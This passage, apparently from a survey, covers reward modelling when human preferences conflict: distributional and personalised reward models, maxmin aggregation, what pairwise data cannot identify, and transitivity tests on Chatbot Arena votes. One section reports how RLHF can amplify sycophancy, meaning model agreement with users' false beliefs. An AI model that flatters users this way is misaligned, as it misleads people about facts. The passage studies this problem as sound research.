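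In one version, the score of y follows a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The loss for a comparison is

−log Φ( (μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random score for y⁺ exceeds an independent random score for y⁻. In the categorical version, the model instead assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores, so a distribution can have several peaks.

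The categorical version can reproduce the running example exactly, which no single score can do. If B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, then A beats B with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. The model also correctly attributes the disagreement to A, because only A's score varies.

But it doesn't settle which response is best. A's mean score is 1.8, so B ranks first. If A's higher score were 5 instead of 3, the win probabilities would be the same, but A's mean would be 3 and A would rank first.

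Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with a measure borrowed from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means that the response alone determines its score. For the scores above, r² is about 0.21, so roughly four fifths of the variation comes from who is judging.

The researchers tested the method in 2023 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model receives no information about which instruction applied. With the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave lower values in the same order. The measure therefore detected the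 known conflict between the two sets of labels.

They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
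| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the risk-averse rule, which scores each answer by the first percentile of its distribution. An answer that is very helpful but also harmful has some very low scores, and the rule uses only those. Ranking answers by the mean of the learned distribution gave a worse result than the standard model, so learning a distribution did not help by itself.

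That rule suits a conflict in which one side should have a veto. It would in principle give any group larger than 1% a veto if it were applied to disagreement between people. In the running example, A's first percentile is 0, so A would come last even if only 2% of annotators disliked it.

### Making the spread mean something

A learned spread is hard to interpret if it comes from comparisons alone. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, this number could differ from prompt to prompt. A larger spread on one prompt therefore doesn't prove that people disagree more about it.

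Their remedy is to add two labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. Suppose a fraction q₁ of judgments put the response above the low bar and a fraction q₂ put it above the high one. With z₁ and z₂ as the matching points on the normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, the spread and the mean are

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, a response that clears them in 84% and 50% of judgments, respectively, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that clears them in 69% and 50% has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

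Fang and colleagues trained reward models on datasets with several annotators per comparison and tested them on RewardBench. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry, 73.2% with the normal model without the extra labels, and 78.4% to 82.1% with them. On HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, the accuracies in the same order were 79.4%, 78.7%, and 79.9% to 83.8%. Learning the spread from comparisons alone therefore made little difference to accuracy.

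The extra labels clearly helped, but it is less clear why. They came from an existing reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as judge, and the Bradley-Terry baseline didn't receive them. Some of the gain may come from the information these labels add about what a good answer looks like. Labels from a single judge also contain no direct information about how people differ.

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it poorly describes a divided public. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings formed separate clusters for 28% of the responses, and 24% of the responses received both low and high ratings.

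Their reward model can represent such patterns because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution of scores. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains, much as image generators produce pictures. Each new starting point gives another score, and 32 scores approximate the distribution.

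Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with the human ratings. For helpfulness, the model's distributions were on average 0.80 from the human ones by one standard measure of distance, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every response. The model also predicted several peaks more often when people disagreed, doing so for 63% of responses with both low and high ratings and 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. Because the model often predicted several peaks even when people nearly agreed, several peaks are only weak evidence that a particular response is contested.

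The new model averaged 66.2% across several reward-model benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model and training data. But knowing the spread hardly changed which response ranked first. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each mean before picking the best of several candidates, accuracy rose by less than 0.4 points in every test. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On one benchmark, setting aside the 30% of decisions with the most overlap between scores raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points.

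All of these models can show that people disagree about A, but not which people like it. A developer who wants to treat the groups fairly, or to give each group what it wants, needs a score that depends on who is asking.

### One reward model per group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. They first bound the damage done by a single one. If a group makes up a share η of the population, the distance between its own reward parameters and the pooled ones is at least

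ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where ε measures how far the group's picks differ from those of the others, and D caps the size of the features. With two groups that make up 90% and 10% of annotators, this minimum is nine times as large for the small group.

A related bound on the trained policy has been called an impossibility result for a single reward. It supports separate rewards less strongly than the name suggests, because no single policy can fully satisfy groups that want different things, however many reward models the developer trains.

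The developer still has to combine the groups' rewards to train one policy. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy that is best for whichever group does worst under it:

π* = arg max over π of min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) }

Here r_u is the reward model of group u, and the second term is the usual penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The justification for this maximin objective is the egalitarian idea that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare.

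In the running example without the penalty, suppose each group's first, second and third choices score 2, 1 and 0. The maximin policy then produces A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average score of 4/3. Maximising the average score weighted by group size would always produce B, as Borda scoring does, while a majority vote would always produce A. The maximin policy ignores group size, so it would be the same if the second group were 4% of annotators instead of 40%. Even when each group's scores are accurate, the policy depends on the rule for combining them.

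The maximin rule also needs a way to compare scores between groups, which the picks don't provide. Adding 1 to all of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted picks, but it makes that group look better off. The maximin policy then produces A two thirds of the time instead of one third. In ordinary RLHF, such a constant has no effect on the policy. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model leaves a free constant for each group, and they remove it by requiring every reward to be a linear function of fixed features. This makes the groups' scores mathematically comparable, but the picks provide no evidence that the comparison is fair.

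### When the worst-off group is small

Even with the right constants, the method depends on a good reward model for the worst-off group, and a small group supplies few comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment with film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell, and they came close to the majority's only once that share reached about 20%.

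Their repair is to assume that every group's reward is a weighted mixture of a few shared traits, such as brevity or correctness. The model learns the traits from everyone's comparisons and each group's weights from that group's comparisons alone. In theory, the error then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's part of it. If a group supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this would improve the rate by a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

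They tested both methods on film reviews and on school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, the majority mainly valued brevity, while the minority mainly valued answers that teach by asking guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
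|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most where the minority was small. On mathematics, it did slightly worse than separate models once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, perhaps because the shared traits described that group imperfectly and the group by then had enough comparisons to train its own model. The results for separate models on mathematics rise and fall irregularly, so the exact crossing point is uncertain. The researchers knew each annotator's group, which real datasets often don't record.

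### One reward model per person

Grouping people can also hide disagreement within each group, so some researchers want a separate reward for each user. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. An expert wants precise terms and no background, a beginner wants the opposite, and an answer halfway between may suit neither.

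A separate reward model for every person would need far too much data, so methods share most of the parameters across users and adjust a small part to each one, or they describe the user in the model's input. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to use the resulting reward model. A developer can train a separate policy for each user, which takes a lot of compute. It takes less compute to keep one policy for everybody and use the personal reward to steer it as it writes, or to choose the best of several finished answers.

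There is little evidence that reward models can model differences between people well. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 test pairs based on real users' questions and descriptions of what each user wanted. For each pair, a language model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the description and one meant not to. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, and the averages were about 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and 1.5 for the second. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject.

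Those figures are weaker evidence about personalisation than they seem, because the main test withheld the user's history. Without information about a user, a model can beat chance only where that user's wishes overlap with general taste. The rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 or more for the others.

Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's raw history to the input. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. The history therefore contained useful information that the reward models couldn't use in raw form. Four methods designed for personalisation did no better than the leading general models, and one scored close to chance. The test put some of these methods at a disadvantage, though, because they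 normally learn from several questions per user and the data contained only one.

Personal reward models also depend on annotators' choices reflecting lasting preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices reflect a weak preference, one formed on the spot, or none at all. Forced choices make this worse, because an indifferent annotator must still choose an option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when data can distinguish this hidden indifference from lasting differences between people. If the data can't, a personal model may learn someone's arbitrary choices as their values. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as those about communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good model should treat them differently from preferences that change with the situation.

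### Does personalisation settle the conflict or move it?

Critics can accept all of this and still object that separate rewards only postpone the decision. If one policy has to serve both groups, someone must choose between the average, the majority and the maximin rule, and no reward model determines which to use. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that methods designed for diversity can still collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

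The obvious reply is to use more than one policy. If the first group always gets A and the second always gets B, everyone gets their first choice, which no single policy can achieve in the running example, and the groups' preferences no longer need to be combined. This seems a complete answer for a poem or an explanation of a technical idea, because the result affects only the person who asked.

Giving each user the model they prefer doesn't work when an answer affects other people. If two users disagree about whether a model should help write a misleading political advertisement, this approach decides the matter in favour of the one who wants the advertisement. Users also shouldn't get different answers to factual questions just because they would like different things to be true.

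Gârbacea accepts this and proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of detail may vary freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everybody. This narrows the conflict considerably, but people also disagree about where the boundaries lie. For example, the choice to open an answer about abortion with the medical facts or the moral dispute could count as a matter of emphasis or of values. Gârbacea would settle the boundaries through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do. This requires the kind of collective decision that separate rewards seemed to avoid, although people can at least see it being made.

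A personalised model that knows a user's tastes and weaknesses can manipulate that user more easily, and one that always agrees may keep people from changing their minds. Gârbacea considers these risks manageable and argues that pooled models influence people too, by making them more alike. She cites a finding that the number of essays taking a neutral position on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of language models. The figure concerns language models in general, so it doesn't show that pooled rewards caused the change.

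Another reply relies on competition between providers instead of boundaries set in advance. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) studies a market in which providers can commit to different behaviour for different users, and users choose which provider to consult. If the providers' aims relate to the users' aims in a certain way, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model in every equilibrium, even if no single provider shares any user's aims. The theorem covers only what users gain for themselves, so it leaves open how one user's personalised answer affects other people.

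## The view that the data, not the model's form, causes the trouble

Some researchers think the more serious problem is in the data. Bradley-Terry scores, pairwise models and flexible estimators treat annotators' choices differently, but they all start from the same choices. If those comparisons leave out something a developer needs to know, changing the form of the model cannot supply it.

In the running example, the two groups' rankings do not determine how much each person gains from each response. Suppose one scale can measure this gain, or utility, for everyone. The table gives two sets of utilities that both fit the rankings.

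| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, majority (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1, minority (40%) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 1, average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.36** |
| Case 2, majority (60%) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2, minority (40%) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Case 2, average** | **0.60** | **0.18** | **0.08** |

In case 1, B is clearly best, because the majority likes it almost as much as A. In case 2, A is more than three times as good as B. The win probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 in both cases, so no model of any form can distinguish the cases. The Bradley-Terry fit always ranks B first and Nash learning from human feedback always chooses A, so each is right in only one case. Separate reward models for the two groups wouldn't help, because each group's picks are the same in both cases.

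### How picks hide strength of feeling

If people's choices are partly random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, those with stronger preferences choose their favourite more often, so the choices can give some information about how strong the preferences are. Pooling different people's choices can still hide that information.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A over B 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose A only 5% of the time. The pooled win probability for A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as if everyone were indifferent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the first group's score gap is 1.39 in favour of A and the second group's is 2.94 in favour of B, so B's average score is higher by 0.35. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so strong preferences count for less in the pooled probability than in the average score.

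Halpern and colleagues make an exception for a linear link because averaging the probabilities would then amount to averaging the reward gaps. But a probability can't rise above 1, so a link can be linear only over a limited range of gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous picks cannot determine the ranking by average reward when there are two responses and annotators never pick at random. Procaccia and colleagues extended this result to Bradley-Terry picks. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove it for any continuous link, provided there are at least two responses and two types of people.

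One possible objection is that the average is the wrong target. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards is the only rule that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. The maximin rule doesn't, because those choices leave a constant undetermined in each group's rewards. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally, but accept that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

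### Asking for more than one pick

A developer can measure how often annotators contradict themselves by asking them about the same pair twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that subtracting this rate from the rate at which two different annotators disagree about a pair leaves the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people.

In the running example, two random annotators disagree about A and B 48% of the time and nobody changes their mind, so the difference between the rate of disagreement and the rate of changed answers is 48 points. If every annotator instead chose A at random 60% of the time, both rates would be 48% and the difference would be zero. Letting annotators abstain also shows how many have no preference.

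In the paper's simulations, repeated labels and abstentions together reliably showed whether a developer should average out the disagreement, personalise the answer or ask further questions. Using only one of them confused two of the three situations with each other. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels per pair and at most 64 of each richer kind. For 95% confidence about a single pair whose true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, the formal guarantee requires about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated ones and 960 with an option to abstain. The method also assumes that an annotator's two labels for the same pair are independent given that person's lasting views, so an annotator who remembers the first label and repeats it will seem more settled than they are.

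Annotators can also choose the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, these choices identify essentially everything in a model where pairwise choices do not. They would distinguish the earlier population, split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, from an indifferent one, even if the developer didn't record who gave each answer. The split population never chooses B, while the indifferent one chooses it a third of the time.

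Neither method can distinguish the two cases in the table, because each person's ranking is the same in both. Telling them apart requires measuring how strong each preference is. A developer could ask annotators whether a preference is strong or slight, or record how long they take to decide, which Halpern and colleagues list as a possible signal of intensity. In case 1, the minority prefers B to A by a full point, while the majority prefers A to B by only 0.1. In case 2, the majority prefers A by 0.9 and the minority prefers B by 0.3. If people decide faster when they feel more strongly, the minority would be quicker in case 1 and the majority in case 2.

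### Using information about annotators

Shirali and colleagues ask how direct preference optimization could use even a little information about who made each pick. Their approximate method starts from the flattening of the link. If m is the average score gap between two responses and v is the variance of that gap across people, then

P(y ≻ y′) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · v

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard direct preference optimization uses only the first term, as if everybody had the same gap.

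In the example where the picks split evenly but B is better by 0.35, the first term predicts that A wins 41% of the time. The second term, with the true variance of 4.5, raises this to 51%, close to the actual 50%. However, the developer has to estimate the variance. They can't do this from anonymous picks, but they can from pairs of picks by the same person, because the pairs show how far people's choices vary together.

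The estimate uses the same flattened curve, so it is about 2.3 in this example, and the prediction rises only to 46%. This may help explain why Shirali and colleagues got better results in a small simulation when they made the correction stronger than the theory prescribes.

An exact method exists, but it requires much more information. Suppose every type of person labels every pair, the types are equally common, and each type follows the Bradley-Terry model. Then the odds that all types choose A, rather than all choosing B, equal the exponential of the sum of their score gaps. A developer can keep only the unanimous samples, fit the policy to them, and divide the fitted score gap by the number of types to recover the average gap.

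If the same population is treated as five equal types, three leaning towards A and two towards B, all five choose A in 0.13% of samples and B in 0.72%. The logarithm of the ratio, divided by five, is −0.35, which is exactly right, but the method discards more than 99% of the samples. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reaches the best policy must discard the samples on which types disagree. In the running example, where picks are never random, the two groups never agree about A and B, so no samples for that pair would remain. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them would use all the labels but require more training.

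A test of the exact method used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The method raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for directly trained policies. The comparison favored the exact method, because the simulation drew labels from all three types until they agreed, while the standard method received one label per pair.

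### When the answers are unreliable

All these methods assume that answers reflect preferences in a stable way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tests this on two datasets in which people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

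Such errors do not appear to be random, so averaging may not remove most of them. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Data cleaning also had a large effect, with no change to the reward model. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

It's less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the limits of the scale. The paper doesn't establish whether filtering improves reward models. Its evidence also comes from scores, and it accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

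A defender of better models could add a reliability parameter for each annotator. But according to the paper, unreliable answers have different causes that need different treatments. A developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but rewrite the instructions if annotators read "helpful" in different ways. Repeating questions can't detect these different readings, because an annotator may apply an unusual one consistently.

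### Who answers, and what they compare

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of choosing different annotators. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on different subsets of the ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

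The way the researchers recorded and combined the ratings had larger effects:

| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 24.2 |
| All ratings, reduced to two options | 19.8 |
| Average rating per response | 22.9 |
| Majority rating per response | 15.8 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, since about three people rated each response. But averaging worked much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per response. Discarding the size of the disagreement therefore seems to hurt even when the number of examples stays the same. GPT-4o mini judged toxicity in these tests, so the results show which data made models less toxic by its standard, not which data best represented the raters.

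The choice of responses to compare can matter as much as the choice of people. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of three political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses. They calculated Borda scores, which depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Changing those frequencies could alter the ranking for 306 questions, and for 136 it could change which option came first. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the comparisons from one option to another was enough to alter the ranking. This sensitivity disappears when the Bradley-Terry form is exact, so the data is not its only cause.

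### A bias that a correct model passes on

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how it can arise even when the link function is correct. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair responses that agree with the user with responses that correct the user. They then average, across pairs, the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the assumed link is correct, agreeing responses have a higher fitted reward on average than correcting ones exactly when this average, calculated with that link, is positive.

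Suppose annotators prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time, and responses within each kind are equally good. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences perfectly and gives agreeing responses a reward 0.41 higher than correcting ones. If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 10% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for departing from that policy raises the rate to about 86%. A general preference model would learn the same 60% preference, and training a policy to win under that model, with no penalty, would produce agreement every time.

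Because the figure averages log-odds, it can differ from a count of which response wins more often. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward favours correction. If the link function is wrong, the reward may also fail to reflect the annotators' bias, unless that bias is large compared with the model's errors.

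Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled more answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those questions and less common on the others. This supports the account of how training amplifies a biased reward. It doesn't show that the bias came from annotators, because the experiment tested finished reward models and did not examine the labels used to train them.

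The proposed remedy lowers the reward for agreeing responses by just enough to keep agreement at the reference policy's level. In the example, this penalty would be 0.41. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the picks don't provide a way to detect either.

### Values from the pretrained model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on, rather than from the labels or the link. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this lasting influence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about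 individual achievement and freedom.

To rule out differences in the data, the researchers trained Gemma and Llama reward models on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much data.

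These results are hard to blame on either the labels or the assumed form. The comparisons may contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, in which case the starting model determines the reward model's preference. More data on that question might help, but a developer would first have to know that it was missing. The tests used very short answers, so the size of the effect on ordinary responses is uncertain.

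### Choosing what to collect takes a model

The main reply to the data-centred view is that a developer can't decide which data are sufficient without assuming something about the people who provide them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, although their aim is to make richer elicitation work. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, which seems to contradict the impossibility results.

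The difference lies in their assumptions. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, everyone's list of weights has the same length (its squares sum to one), and the developer can find comparisons that test any combination of features. Suppose each person answers one randomly chosen comparison, and the developer records the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, scaled to length one. For any one person, the average of these records over many random comparisons would point in the direction of that person's weights. Because everyone's list of weights has the same length, averaging the records across people gives the population's average weights multiplied by a known constant, which is enough to calculate average utility.

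With only one comparison per person, a developer still can't learn how widely utilities vary, which they need to know to take inequality into account. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, as is one comparison that also records whether the preference is strong.

People's picks don't determine the length of their weights, so assuming equal lengths can decide whether A or B has the higher average utility. Suppose the grades for candour and tact are the same as before (1 and 0 for A, 0.6 and 0.6 for B), and the majority puts 80% of its weight on candour while the minority puts 20%. If everyone's weights have length one, B has the highest average utility, at 0.73 against 0.68 for A. If the minority cares half as much about everything, its weights are half as long and everyone's picks stay the same, but A wins by 0.63 to 0.58.

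Other kinds of data depend on similar assumptions. Response times measure the strength of a preference only if slow readers aren't mistaken for undecided ones. Repeated choices measure it only if people are equally prone to choosing at random, since otherwise a careless annotator with strong views looks nearly indifferent. Answers of "strongly" and "slightly" are comparable only if people use the words in the same way.

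A developer can test some of this, for example by timing annotators on questions with obvious answers to see who reads slowly. But even perfect information about each person's choices would not show whether one unit of benefit to a member of the majority equals one unit to a member of the minority, and both averages for B, 0.94 and 0.18, rest on the assumption that it does.

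## Do real preferences break the single-score assumption?

The two-group example and the three-group cycle are invented. A single score can't represent either one, but that matters for training only if real choices resemble them. Real choices could break the assumption if no one set of scores can produce the win probabilities of all pairs, with cycles as the extreme case. They could also break it if the choice between two responses depends on something outside the pair, such as another response on the screen or the annotator's purpose.

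### Where cycles come from

If a table of picks shows A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, individual annotators may have inconsistent preferences, or the cycle may come from pooling the picks of people who are each consistent. It may also be noise, because picks drawn from an exact Bradley-Terry model sometimes form cycles when each pair is compared only once. For example, if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.94, and the three picks form a cycle about 7.5% of the time. Coin-flip picks would form one 25% of the time.

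Pooling consistent people can produce cycles of only limited strength. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so any mixture of such rankings satisfies

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

The three-group cycle, with a 2/3 majority for each pair, is exactly at this limit. If all three majorities were 70%, some of the choices would have to come from people who weren't following a consistent ranking.

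The classic evidence that an individual's preferences can form a cycle is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. One experiment used a series of gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some people chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing gambles far apart in the series. The car buyers described earlier follow a similar rule. Tversky selected his eight participants from eighteen volunteers because they showed signs of this pattern in a first session, so the result doesn't indicate how common it is.

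Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that one person's repeated choices are also pooled data. Someone whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can violate weak transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. They tested the inequality above instead, and choices from older studies and a new experiment were mostly compatible with it. Transitive preferences that change over time therefore explain much of what had looked like cyclic preferences in individuals.

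### Tests of transitivity and of fit

Most tests assume transitivity unless there is evidence against it, so a small dataset passes easily. The test in Toyoda (2026), *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead requires evidence for transitivity. For each set of three items, it compares the likelihood of the choices under the observed win rates with their likelihood under the closest probabilities that break weak transitivity. If twice the difference in log-likelihood exceeds 4.23 for every set of three, the data support weak transitivity at the 5% level. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of items.

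In the running example, weak transitivity would fail if the probability that A beats C fell from 0.6 to 0.5. If the observed shares matched the true ones, about 105 comparisons of each pair would be enough to rule out this failure. If A beat C only 55% of the time, about 420 comparisons of each pair would be needed. Toyoda ran the test only on simulated data, so the test has not yet confirmed or rejected anything about real choices.

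Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test the stronger assumption that results are differences between scores. Their main method needs the size of each win, such as a points margin. It finds the scores that fit best, adds up the squared errors, and compares the total with what noise alone would produce. They applied it to nine seasons of the US National Basketball Association and rejected a single score per team in all nine, though only narrowly in 2023–24.

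That rejection could come from cycles in which each team usually beats the next, or from the kind of failure in the running example, where the majorities are consistent but the sizes of the wins don't add up. Teams also change during a season through injuries and trades, and the model treats such changes as independent noise.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives a probability for each level of transitivity instead of a single judgment on whether the data are transitive. The model also estimates how much of a cycle comes from known features of the pairing. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests among animals.

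None of these three applications involves people comparing language-model responses, and Singh and Davidov's test would not work on ordinary preference data. They prove that it can't detect anything if the compared pairs form no closed loop. A typical dataset has two responses per prompt, so it has no loops. It can't provide evidence for or against a cycle unless a developer assumes something that connects different prompts.

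### Human votes between language models

Chatbot Arena avoids this problem because it compares the same language models many times. However, its items are models, and each win rate pools many prompts and voters.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three weak models, out of 20, in 33,000 early Arena conversations. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists the same three as a violation of weak transitivity. Each pair of models had about 174 conversations on average, which gives a win rate a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a cycle of narrow majorities could easily be noise. The cycle also didn't affect which model ranked first, because GPT-4 beat every other model.

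*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides better evidence. It reports a cyclic part in Arena votes that is larger than sampling noise would produce and that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent. Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds for a pair equal the true gap multiplied by the attention the pair receives. Suppose everyone would agree on reflection that A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. The picks could then look much like the running example, with narrow majorities for A over both B and C and a large majority for B over C. The Bradley-Terry fit would wrongly put B first, even though every majority favored the better option.

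Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. The log-odds are 1.37 times as large as predicted for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its non-tied votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other models imply only 60.3%. A newer and much smaller set of votes gave factors of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, respectively.

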